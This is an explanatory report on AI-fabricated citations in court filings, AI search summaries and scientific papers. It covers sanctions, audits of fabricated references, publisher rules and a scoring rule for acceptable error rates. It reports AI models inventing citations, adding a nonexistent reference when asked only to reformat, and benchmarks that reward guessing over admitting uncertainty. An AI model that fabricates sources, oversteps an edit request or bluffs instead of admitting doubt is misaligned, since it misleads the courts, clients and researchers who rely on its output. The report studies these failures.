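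Counts of such cases vary. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin maintains the best-known database, and Westlaw and Lexis attach warnings to decisions that discuss suspect citations. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a much higher figure from an unnamed public tracker.

| Source of the count | US cases by early June 2026 | Federal | State or territorial |
|---|---|---|---|
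| Charlotin's database | 1,058 | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis warnings | 889 | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw warnings | 797 | 645 | 152 |
| Tracker cited by Voss | 1,598 | not given | not given |

Charlotin's database also covers other countries, so 1,598 may be a worldwide total that Voss took for an American one. It could also come from a tracker with a looser definition. The figure of 1,058 is safer because its source is clear and the two legal databases have similar counts. Voss also says the total was roughly 200 a year earlier. The growth is probably real, but some of it may reflect judges and opponents checking more carefully.

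About 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, and about 40% involve lawyers. Experts have been caught too. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation, prepared a filing for Minnesota's defence of its ban on AI-generated election content. Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* reports that the filing contained AI-invented citations and that the judge told lawyers to verify such material.

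Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-assisted research, so these counts cannot be used to calculate an error rate. The counts include only cases in which someone noticed the problem and a court wrote about it. Courts also recognise a nonexistent case or quotation more easily than a real case that the filing misrepresents. The counts therefore probably miss a larger share of misattributions and overstatements than of fabricated references.

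Courts may catch more of these errors than most institutions because each side has a strong reason to look for mistakes in the other's work. The plaintiffs found the false citations in Hancock's filing, and the plaintiffs' lawyer found those in HHS's notices. No opponent checks a company's internal research report, so a false citation in it could easily go unnoticed.

### Sanctions and the duty to verify

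Penalties depend on how many citations are false and how the person responsible behaves. At the lower end, LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* describes a court that fined a lawyer $3,500 and ordered the lawyer to inform the bar. At the upper end, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 over filings with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, according to Voss.

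AI tools can invent evidence as well as legal citations. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer for using police testimony that ChatGPT had made up in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Invented testimony is potentially more serious than an invented precedent because checking it means going through the trial record, whereas anyone can look up a precedent in a public database.

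Dishonesty makes the penalty worse. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the lawyer had been dishonest about citing four invented cases, and had also neglected clients' cases and made false statements to courts. The suspension is therefore a poor guide to the penalty for a lawyer who cited four invented cases but admitted the mistake.

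When a lawyer files false citations, the client can lose more than the lawyer. In *Prososki v. Regan*, before the Nebraska Supreme Court in March 2026, a man was appealing the terms of his divorce. His lawyer's brief contained at least 20 fictitious or inaccurate citations, according to *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer; Explanation For Errors 'Lacks Credibility'* (Mealey's, 2026). Deloitte was able to replace its report, but the court refused the lawyer's request to replace the brief. It struck out the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline.

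Under *Prososki*, a lawyer's duties of honesty and competence are the same with or without AI. The duty of candour forbids a lawyer from knowingly making false statements to a court, and Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan* reports that failing to verify a citation counts as "knowingly". Under this reading, a lawyer who relies on a tool without checking its citations is still responsible for any false ones.

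Florida's court rules now require people to verify in their filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The state's Supreme Court introduced this requirement in late May 2026. A working link to a real case would satisfy only the first half of it, since the filing could still cite the case inaccurately.

### A fake citation does not prove that AI wrote it

In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two invented cases in a brief for a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but could not explain where they came from. She said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court did not determine their origin. The court removed the two citations and the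 arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

The denial doesn't rule out AI use, because it covers only the writing of the section. Someone could have used an AI tool for the research or copied the citations from another document. People can also invent or garble references without AI, so an invented case is only circumstantial evidence of AI use. Cooper's "hallmark" remark about the HHS notices is an inference of the same kind. The Nebraska court was similarly careful in *Prososki*, calling the brief "potentially AI-generated", according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026).

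At least one database was less careful. Axis Intelligence, which tracks failures of language models, listed *Smith* among 48 documented incidents and named generative AI as the system responsible, although its published rules exclude judgments that don't establish where the false citations came from. The entry cited a real source and summarized it correctly, including the lawyer's denial, but the source didn't support the classification. Researchers who use such databases to measure AI errors should check why each entry was included.

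The court applied the same duty to verify regardless of the origin. The two Nebraska cases differ in how much the court threw out. In *Smith*, it removed two citations and their arguments but kept the rest of the brief. In *Prososki*, where there were at least 20 errors and the court did not believe the explanations for them, it struck out everything. Readers deciding how much of a faulty research report to reject can also sensibly consider the number of errors and the author's explanation of them.

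### Google's liability for its own summaries

Responsibility was fairly clear in these cases because the lawyers had signed their filings. It is less clear when an AI system publishes a false statement directly to the public. In May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Voss reports that the court treated a summary as Google's "own statement" and not as a search result it merely displays.

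Search engines have long had legal protection for showing what other people have written. If a web page defames someone, the victim can sue its author. But an AI summary may contain a claim that appears on none of the pages it cites. The people who wrote those pages never made it, so it is hard to see whose statement it could be except the search company's.

The argument is weaker when the summary accurately copies a false claim from a source, because that claim is supported and has another author. If everything in a summary is Google's own statement, Google would be liable for the copied error too. Voss's brief account doesn't give the facts of the case, so it doesn't show how broadly the court ruled.

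Regional courts in Germany are usually courts of first instance, and the losing side can normally appeal. Courts elsewhere can also decide differently. Unlike a search summary, a research assistant's report usually goes to a single user, who then decides whether to publish it. If the user publishes it, a court might hold the user, the vendor, or both responsible.

### Who pays

| Setting | Who answered for the error | Who else lost something |
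|---|---|---|
| Consultancy report | Deloitte, which repaid part of its fee | The department, which paid for a faulty report and had to replace it twice |
| Government policy | HHS, whose policy the court suspended | Organisations that lost grants, although mainly because of the policy itself |
| Court filing | The lawyer, through a fine, suspension or referral for discipline | The client, who may lose an appeal, and the opponents and court staff who check the citations |
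| AI search summary | Google, under the Munich ruling | Whoever the false statement harmed |

In the first three settings, the organisation or person that issued the document was held responsible for it, not the company that made the AI tool. Some of those companies had encouraged trust in their products. LLRX found that in 2024 LexisNexis published a post titled "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". LexisNexis later changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy". The lawyer who had to pay $3,500 had quoted the original post to the court as a reason for relying on the tool.

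LexisNexis promised less than the title suggests. The post said the company was promising only that every linked citation would be free of hallucinations, not that the product would be perfect. LLRX also found that the main vendors were more cautious than expected, though most still claimed too much. Such claims cover whether a cited case exists, but not whether it supports the argument.

People affected by a document often have no contract with its author. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) states that the firm prepared it solely for the Australian government and accepts no duty of care to anyone else. Deloitte could return part of its fee to the department, but a jobseeker who lost payments because of a mistake in the review would first have to overcome that disclaimer to get compensation from the firm.

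## Fabricated references in science and the credibility of AI-written research

Peer reviewers have less reason than an opponent in court to look up a doubtful citation, and most of those surveyed in *GhostCite* admitted that they don't check references thoroughly. Researchers have therefore begun to count fabricated references by machine, since a program can check whether a title exists. Misattributions are probably more common, but nobody can yet count them on the same scale.

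### Two audits

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three hold preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, is an archive of biomedical journal articles, of which they sampled 10%.

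Their program looked for each title in two large databases of scholarly works and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and corrected titles the program had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. The last step was a search of Google Scholar. Some references still unmatched after these steps are real works that no database lists. To allow for them, Zhao and colleagues measured how often references went unmatched before language models came into wide use, and counted only the excess over that level as fabricated. The method can estimate how many references are fabricated but can't identify which ones.

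The excess appeared in 2023 and grew fastest from mid-2024. By August 2025 it had reached these levels:

| Collection | Excess, as a share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN's rate is by far the highest, but it is based on much less data than the others, since 767 fabricated references at a rate of 1.91% implies only about 40,000 references that month. Nearly two thirds of the total comes from PubMed Central, where most articles have been peer reviewed. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year.

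The other large audit is a letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, published in May 2026. It covers nearly 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team checked each reference that had a PubMed identifier (the number PubMed gives to every article it lists) by comparing its title with the article under that number. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) explains that when the two differed, the team used AI to set aside mere formatting differences. The team then searched four databases for the remaining titles and counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them.

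Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 in 2,810 papers failed this test. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. News reports often give a twelvefold rise, but that is the rise in fabricated references per 10,000 papers, from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in late 2025. Publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

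### Why the totals differ so much

Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their results there differ widely. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, 27 times the rate Topaz and colleagues found a few months later.

Much of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues left out. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that they excluded references without a PubMed identifier, about 28.5 million out of 125.6 million. A nonexistent paper has no identifier, so a fabricated reference can have one only if a person or program attached a wrong number to it. Most fabricated references are therefore probably among those the team never checked. If Zhao and colleagues' whole excess were there,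 about 1.2% of the unchecked references would be fabricated, which is believable.

Topaz and colleagues also found that 91% of the references they flagged were fabricated, but they did not test how many fabricated references they missed. Even if about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are false alarms, the true number in PubMed Central is almost certainly higher.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too low because their test accepts real titles with invented co-authors. The test also accepts nonexistent titles that Google Scholar shows several papers citing, so the most widely copied fabrications count as real. The estimate could be too high if anything else made references harder to match after 2022. For example, databases may not yet list all the very recent work that papers from 2025 cite. But language models are probably the main cause of the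 increase, because arXiv papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports a third estimate, which *Nature*'s news team based on a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. An AI tool ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist, or about 1.6% of the full sample. If the rate were the same across all scholarly publications from that year, more than 110,000 would be affected.

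Searching further down the list would have turned up more fabricated references, but the five publishers may not represent the rest. Still, 1.6% is close to the rates at computer-science conferences in 2025, which were 1.1% at one conference and 2.6% across three others. A reasonable working estimate is that 1% to 3% of papers published in 2025 contain at least one fabricated reference.

### Which papers contain them

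Most affected papers contain only a few fabricated references. In Topaz and colleagues' audit, 91% had one or two, but in a cancer journal's article on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the article's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. Two people were core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained a total of 15 fabricated references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria. This looks like the work of a paper mill, a business that sells papers or places on their author lists.

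Paper mills can't account for most of the rise, though. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1. Ordinary authors seem to accept a language model's suggested references without looking up every one. These authors tend to be newer to research. Before 2023, last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% less than last authors on comparable papers. That gap had closed by 2025, so the authors most likely to add fabricated references now publish much more than they used to.

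The fabrications also tend to credit researchers who are already prolific. The real researchers they named had, on average, 69% more publications than authors named in comparable genuine references.

### How a false reference spreads

Screening stops some fabricated references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators reject contain them at more than four times the rate of those they accept, but 79% of fabricated references still get through. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to publication in a journal, and 85% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. But the chief executive of Grounded AI, whose tool *Nature* used, told Naddaf and Quill that the tool flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published papers, so publishers must be catching many of them. Both can be true if journals reject many bad papers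 outright but seldom correct the reference lists of papers they accept.

The editors of a higher-education journal co-wrote an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or listed the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

A fabricated reference can start to look genuine once it is published. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains how this happens in Google Scholar. When a reference matches no document in its index, Google Scholar may create a bare entry marked "[CITATION]", with a title and a citation count but no abstract and usually no link. These entries are useful for real works that exist only in print, but a nonexistent paper can get one too, and every author who copies the reference adds to its count. Zhao and colleagues found that citation-only entries have increased steeply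 since 2024.

Citations of nonexistent works, which Tay calls "ghost references", are older than language models. One example, credited to two real education researchers, had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay admits that these dates may be wrong because the papers came from poor-quality outlets, but human error is a plausible cause of ghost references. Authors misremember titles, merge two papers into one and copy references from other bibliographies. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it.

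An AI research assistant that searches the web can find these fake references. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the education paper, it replied that the paper existed and gave as its source a web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the paper as fake, but not consistently. Searching for confirmation can therefore make the problem worse, because each new citation gives later searches another page that seems to confirm the paper exists.

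Zhao and colleagues warn of a second route, in which future models learn fabricated references from papers in their training text. Tay thinks this is unlikely because any one fabricated reference appears too rarely to have much influence on what a model writes. Tay's argument is stronger for individual references, and only the web-search route has a demonstrated example.

A claim backed by a fabricated reference can also spread even if nobody copies the reference. A review article may repeat the claim and cite the paper that made it. That paper exists, so anyone who checks the review's references will find them all genuine. Topaz and colleagues worry about this because doctors' treatment guidelines rely on reviews. They found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers.

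That difference doesn't show that review authors are more careless, since reviews usually have much longer reference lists and the rate per reference may be no higher. The worry about guidelines is reasonable, but it is based on how guidelines are written, and the audit did not trace any fabricated reference into a guideline or treatment decision.

### What conferences, journals and arXiv do about it

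*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, January 2026) reported that the company GPTZero had found more than 100 fabricated references in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. A few weeks earlier, GPTZero had found 50 fabricated references in papers under review at another leading AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

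ICLR had already announced, in *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*, that it treats fabricated references as a breach of its ethics code and rejects any paper that contains them. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for a manual check. Many were false alarms, such as foreign titles that the authors had translated into English. According to ICLR's later account of the process, at least three people looked at each flagged paper before a rejection, and authors could appeal. ICLR hasn't revealed how many papers it rejected for fabricated references, but it was at most 779, the number it rejected for rule violations of all kinds.

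The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, went further and rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference, after final checks found nonexistent references in all of them. The ACL acknowledged in its statement that some authors may already have booked their travel. The rule applies whether a person or a model invented the reference.

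The arXiv rule has attracted the most attention because it punishes authors as well as rejecting papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced it in a thread on X in May 2026. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the rule applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check a language model's output. Such evidence includes fabricated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers.

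The main rules are these:

| Who | What triggers the penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output | One-year ban; later submissions must first pass peer review elsewhere |
| ICLR 2026 | A confirmed fabricated reference | Rejection, with an appeal |
| ACL 2026 | A reference to nonexistent literature | Rejection, even after acceptance; authors may resubmit in the normal way |
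| NeurIPS 2026 | A breach of its code of conduct, which includes fabricated references | No fixed penalty; may include loss of publication status and a report to the author's institution |
| Springer Nature | A fabricated reference in a submission | Withdrawal of the submission |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | A fabricated reference in a submission | Rejection, or revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |

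The NeurIPS row is based on the conference's handbook for authors and reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) also allows authors to use any tool they like. Individual editors can be stricter than their publisher. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal at Taylor & Francis, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January over fake references. She does not let those authors resubmit.

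arXiv's rule may be milder than it sounds. According to heise online, arXiv gives no warning before a ban, but a moderator must confirm a documented violation and the author can appeal. Dietterich said that banned authors would have to get later papers accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before submitting them to arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv will ask for this "in a number of cases", and that the restriction typically ends after three such papers. Co-authors who agreed to be listed normally all share responsibility, but arXiv would let a collaboration of thousands find and punish the person responsible.

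Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule. Thousands of manuscripts a year would fall under it, and staff must judge each one and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, authors may decide the risk is worth taking. Richardson's objection would apply less to the conferences, which can screen every submission before a deadline, though ICLR's experience suggests that this still takes a lot of human labour.

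### When a false reference counts as misconduct

A conference can reject a paper simply because a reference doesn't exist, but a finding of misconduct is a judgement about the author. Two Nordic cases from 2026 had different outcomes.

Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. The allegation was that her book *The AI Paradox* contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. Dignum denied that the references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes", according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). The dismissal means she was not found guilty of misconduct, but it doesn't establish that every reference in the book is correct.

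In Denmark a month earlier, the equivalent board concluded that Hans Bonde, a sports historian at the University of Copenhagen, had used AI to fabricate passages and sources in a research article. Bonde admitted making mistakes, according to B.T.'s *Professor brugte fiktive kilder lavet af kunstig intelligens* (2026).

Scholars disagree about when a fabricated reference amounts to misconduct. Naddaf and Quill describe a proposal by the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini for reviews and studies of the literature. Under this proposal, citing nonexistent works is data fabrication, and therefore misconduct, if those works serve as data that directly support the findings. This is a sensible test because a review has no other data. A fabricated reference in the introduction to a laboratory study would need a public correction, but it would not be invented data.

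### Does one fabricated reference discredit a paper?

Dietterich answers that if authors didn't check what the model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Jessica (2026) makes the argument in more detail in a statistics blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*. Authors cite earlier work as evidence for their claims, so a made-up reference is made-up evidence and deserves the same response as a made-up experimental result. Authors who let a language model handle their references without checking them either don't know that models invent things or don't care enough about getting facts right. Jessica thinks the first explanation can usually be ruled out for machine-learning researchers, which leaves the second.

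In response to GPTZero's findings, the NeurIPS board said that fabricated references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, because an author may have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. Jessica tells of a similar case, in which a friend gave a model a complete and correct list of references just before a deadline and asked it only to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper that listed the friend as an author alongside famous researchers.

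The friend had evidently checked the references, but not again after the model edited them. A fabricated reference therefore proves only that nobody checked the final list, and Dietterich infers more than that. Careful researchers may have finished the experiments months earlier.

However, there is some evidence that papers with fabricated references tend to have other faults. Such references are several times more common in the manuscripts that arXiv rejects, even though its moderators don't systematically check references. Chris Graf, who heads research integrity at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors can document an innocent slip, such as one made by a translation tool, but that fabricated references more often reflect broader problems with the content. GPTZero's chief executive said that about half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or made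 heavy use of AI. Detectors of AI writing make mistakes, and GPTZero sells one, but even by its own estimate the other half did not obviously fit that description.

One fabricated reference should make a reader considerably more suspicious, but it doesn't settle the matter. How suspicious depends partly on what the reference looks like. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a dental journal citing a garbled version of one of his preprints, with the wrong journal and a DOI that didn't lead to it. One of the authors blamed a language model's suggestion and said the conclusions were unaffected, and the journal corrected the reference. In a later post for Singapore Management University's library, Tay mentions a much more worrying case, a Springer Nature article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly did not exist. The publisher retracted the article.

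How much a fabricated reference matters also depends on which part of the paper the reader wants to use. A proof or an experiment can be sound without its reference list, as Deloitte's main finding could be, but a literature review can't. A reader who finds one fabricated reference in a review should not rely on any other statement there without opening its source.

Jessica also argues that if conferences excuse fabricated references whenever the main results hold up, authors will keep taking the risk. This argument applies whether or not a paper is right, so it is a good reason to reject papers but not to disbelieve them. Some of the 100 or so papers that ACL threw out probably had sound results, and rejecting them may still have been the right policy.

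One commenter on Jessica's post objected that many citations are a formality, like the studies health researchers cite to show that a disease is bad. A false reference of that kind does little to weaken the argument. But readers can't tell from the reference list which citations the authors considered a formality, and authors can leave out a citation they don't need.

### Papers written mostly or wholly by AI

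When a model writes the whole text, the references can be much less reliable than those in the published literature. Naddaf and Quill describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on three mental-health disorders. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often in the DOI. About 44% of all the references were both real and correct.

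GPT-4o is an old model, and assistants that retrieve papers from a scholarly database do far better. Tay checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found errors in some details but no fabricated papers. Fabrication is the easiest failure to detect, and tools that avoid it can still misattribute claims. A clean reference list is therefore weaker evidence of care than it was when a person had to compile it.

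Good prose may also be losing its value as a sign of quality. According to another comment under Jessica's post, *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, a 2025 study in *Science*, found that papers with more complex sentences were more likely to be accepted for publication if they were written without AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. This is a correlation, but a plausible explanation is that complex writing used to take effort and skill, and a model can now produce it as easily for a weak paper as for a strong one.

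Some venues consider how a paper was written as well as whether it is correct. ICLR rejects papers that use language models extensively without disclosing it. The 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, requires people to write the text substantially themselves and allows AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. Authors must also state how they used AI. The main NeurIPS track does not restrict AI to editing.

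Undisclosed AI use can have worse consequences for an author than a rejected paper. Santiago Schnell resigned as provost of Dartmouth College after a faculty investigation found undisclosed AI assistance in some of his academic writing and in an opinion article, according to International Business Times UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns After Investigation* (2026).

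None of these audits and rules show how readers react when a paper states that AI wrote it. If readers trust such papers less regardless of quality, careful authors have a reason to hide their use of AI, and disclosure will mostly identify the honest ones. Readers also most need to know whether anyone opened the cited papers and compared them with the claims, and a statement that AI helped with the writing leaves that out.

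## Choosing an acceptable error rate

Courts and conferences punish false references after someone finds them, but their rules set no standard for how reliable a report must be before anyone uses it. An assistant could guarantee that a long report has no errors only by leaving out nearly everything, so whoever commissions or publishes the report has to accept some risk of error. The acceptable rate can vary widely depending on how much harm a wrong claim does, how many claims the report makes, how well people do the same work, and which kinds of error are involved.

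### Weighing a wrong claim against a missing one

A wrong claim does harm, but omitting a correct one also loses useful information. Kalai and colleagues turn this trade-off into a rule for grading test questions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold the examiner announces in advance.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

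p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) > 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and cancelling pt from both sides leaves p > t. Answering is therefore better only when confidence is above t.

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues list 2 points for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) The table shows the expected score for answering. When that score is negative, "I don't know" is the better response.

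| Probability of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.75 (lose 3) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Most tests of language models score answers as in the "no penalty" column. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns something on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when it is unsure. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Letting the model search doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

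The same rule works for a research report. If its publisher judges that it takes L right claims to make up for one wrong claim, the assistant should include a claim only when its confidence is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 90% when L is 9 and 99% when L is 99.

This threshold differs from an error rate. Suppose a report has 80 claims that are each 99% likely to be right and 20 that are each 91% likely. All 100 pass a 90% threshold, but the expected error rate is only 2.6%.

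It is better to apply an error limit to each claim than to the report's average, because a limit on the average can let through claims that should have been left out. Suppose a correct claim gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so that a report breaks even at an average error rate of 10%. A report with 90 claims that are each 99% likely to be correct and ten that are each 60% likely has an expected error rate of 4.9%, well below the break-even rate. But each of the ten weak claims loses 3 points on average, and cutting them would raise the expected score from 51 to 81.

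The rule also assumes that leaving out a claim does no harm. But omitting a real side effect from a report on a drug can do more harm than mentioning a doubtful one. If an omission loses c points, the threshold falls to (L − c)/(1 + L). With L at 9 and c at 2, it falls from 90% to 70%. In practice, the assistant can usually mention the side effect and state how uncertain it is, instead of asserting it flatly or leaving it out.

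The main difficulty is choosing L. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The person who chooses L may also not be the one harmed by an error. Deloitte and the Australian government could agree on how much an error in the welfare review would matter to them, but a jobseeker might have set L much higher.

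Even a rough acceptable error rate is better than none, because it gives everyone the same target. Kalai and colleagues point out that some national exams already tell students the penalty for a wrong answer. They argue that one model may be best at every threshold if the threshold is stated, but that each model has to trade accuracy against completeness if it isn't.

The assistant must also be able to follow the target, so it needs to estimate fairly accurately how likely it is to be right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a training method for this and notes that an earlier method failed to make models behave differently at different targets.

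### Counting errors per report

The person who signs a report often cares more about whether it contains any errors than about each claim. If each of a report's n claims independently has the same probability e of being wrong, the chance that the report has no errors is (1 − e)^n. The table shows the share of reports that would contain at least one error.

| Error rate per claim | 20 claims | 100 claims | 300 claims |
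|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 14% |

If an assistant gets 99% of its claims right, 63% of its 100-claim reports would contain at least one error. For 95% of those reports to be free of errors, the error rate per claim would have to be about 0.05%, or one claim in 2,000. For 300-claim reports, it would have to be about one in 5,800.

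In real reports, errors tend to cluster. If an assistant misreads a source and bases ten claims on it, all ten may be wrong. Suppose a report has 100 claims in ten groups of ten, and each group has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong. The error rate per claim is still 1%, but only about 10% of reports contain an error, compared with 63% when errors are independent. Each of those reports has at least ten errors.

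Clustering therefore leaves more reports free of errors but puts more errors in the faulty ones. If errors were independent, finding one would give a reader no new reason to doubt the other claims. When errors cluster, the reader should suspect every claim that rests on the same source, and perhaps the rest of the report if the cause could be a poor search or a hard topic. Because the same average error rate per claim can occur with or without clustering, a publisher should set limits on the error rate both per claim and per report.

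A per-report standard suits documents in which one mistake can do serious harm, such as a court filing. But it counts a misrounded figure the same as an invented trial, and it favours short reports over thorough ones. Splitting a 100-claim report into five parts would greatly increase the share of error-free documents without correcting any errors. Kalai and colleagues count a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, but they add that it would be natural to consider how many it contains.

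A more practical standard covers only the critical claims, those that would change the report's conclusions or what a reader does if they were wrong. If ten of the 100 claims are critical, an error rate of about 0.5% on those claims would leave 95% of reports with no critical errors. That is ten times the rate allowed when the standard covers all 100 claims. The publisher can then set a looser limit for the other 90.

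### How often people get it wrong

Medical researchers have studied for decades how often authors misrepresent the papers they cite. They call any claim attributed to a source a "quotation", even if it doesn't repeat the source's words. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and found errors in 25.4% of references. In 11.9% of references, the error was major, and the source did not support the claim at all. At that rate, an article with 50 references would have about six major errors on average.

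Their update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. It found errors in 16.9% of quotations and major errors in 8.0%. These rates are lower than those in the 2015 analysis because they were calculated differently. The earlier analysis mostly divided errors by the number of references, while the update divides them by the number of quotations, which is larger because authors often cite a reference more than once. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the error rate for the studies from the 2015 analysis in the new way, they got 17.0%. They also found no improvement over about 40 years.

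The new figure could be somewhat too low. For 22 studies that had counted only references, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations by assuming an average of 1.56 per reference. Those studies averaged 12.7% errors with this adjustment and would have averaged about 20% without it. The other studies averaged 21.5%, so the adjustment could explain most of the gap. However, *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) also counted per quotation and estimated 14.5%. A reasonable range for the error rate is between one in seven and one in five.

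The 8.0% figure for major errors is a better comparison for unsupported claims than the totals, which include minor slips such as "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The totals also include citing a review instead of the original study, which many researchers count as an error even if the review supports the claim. Minor errors are also harder to agree on. In the one study that measured this separately, two judges' agreement on minor errors was only 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

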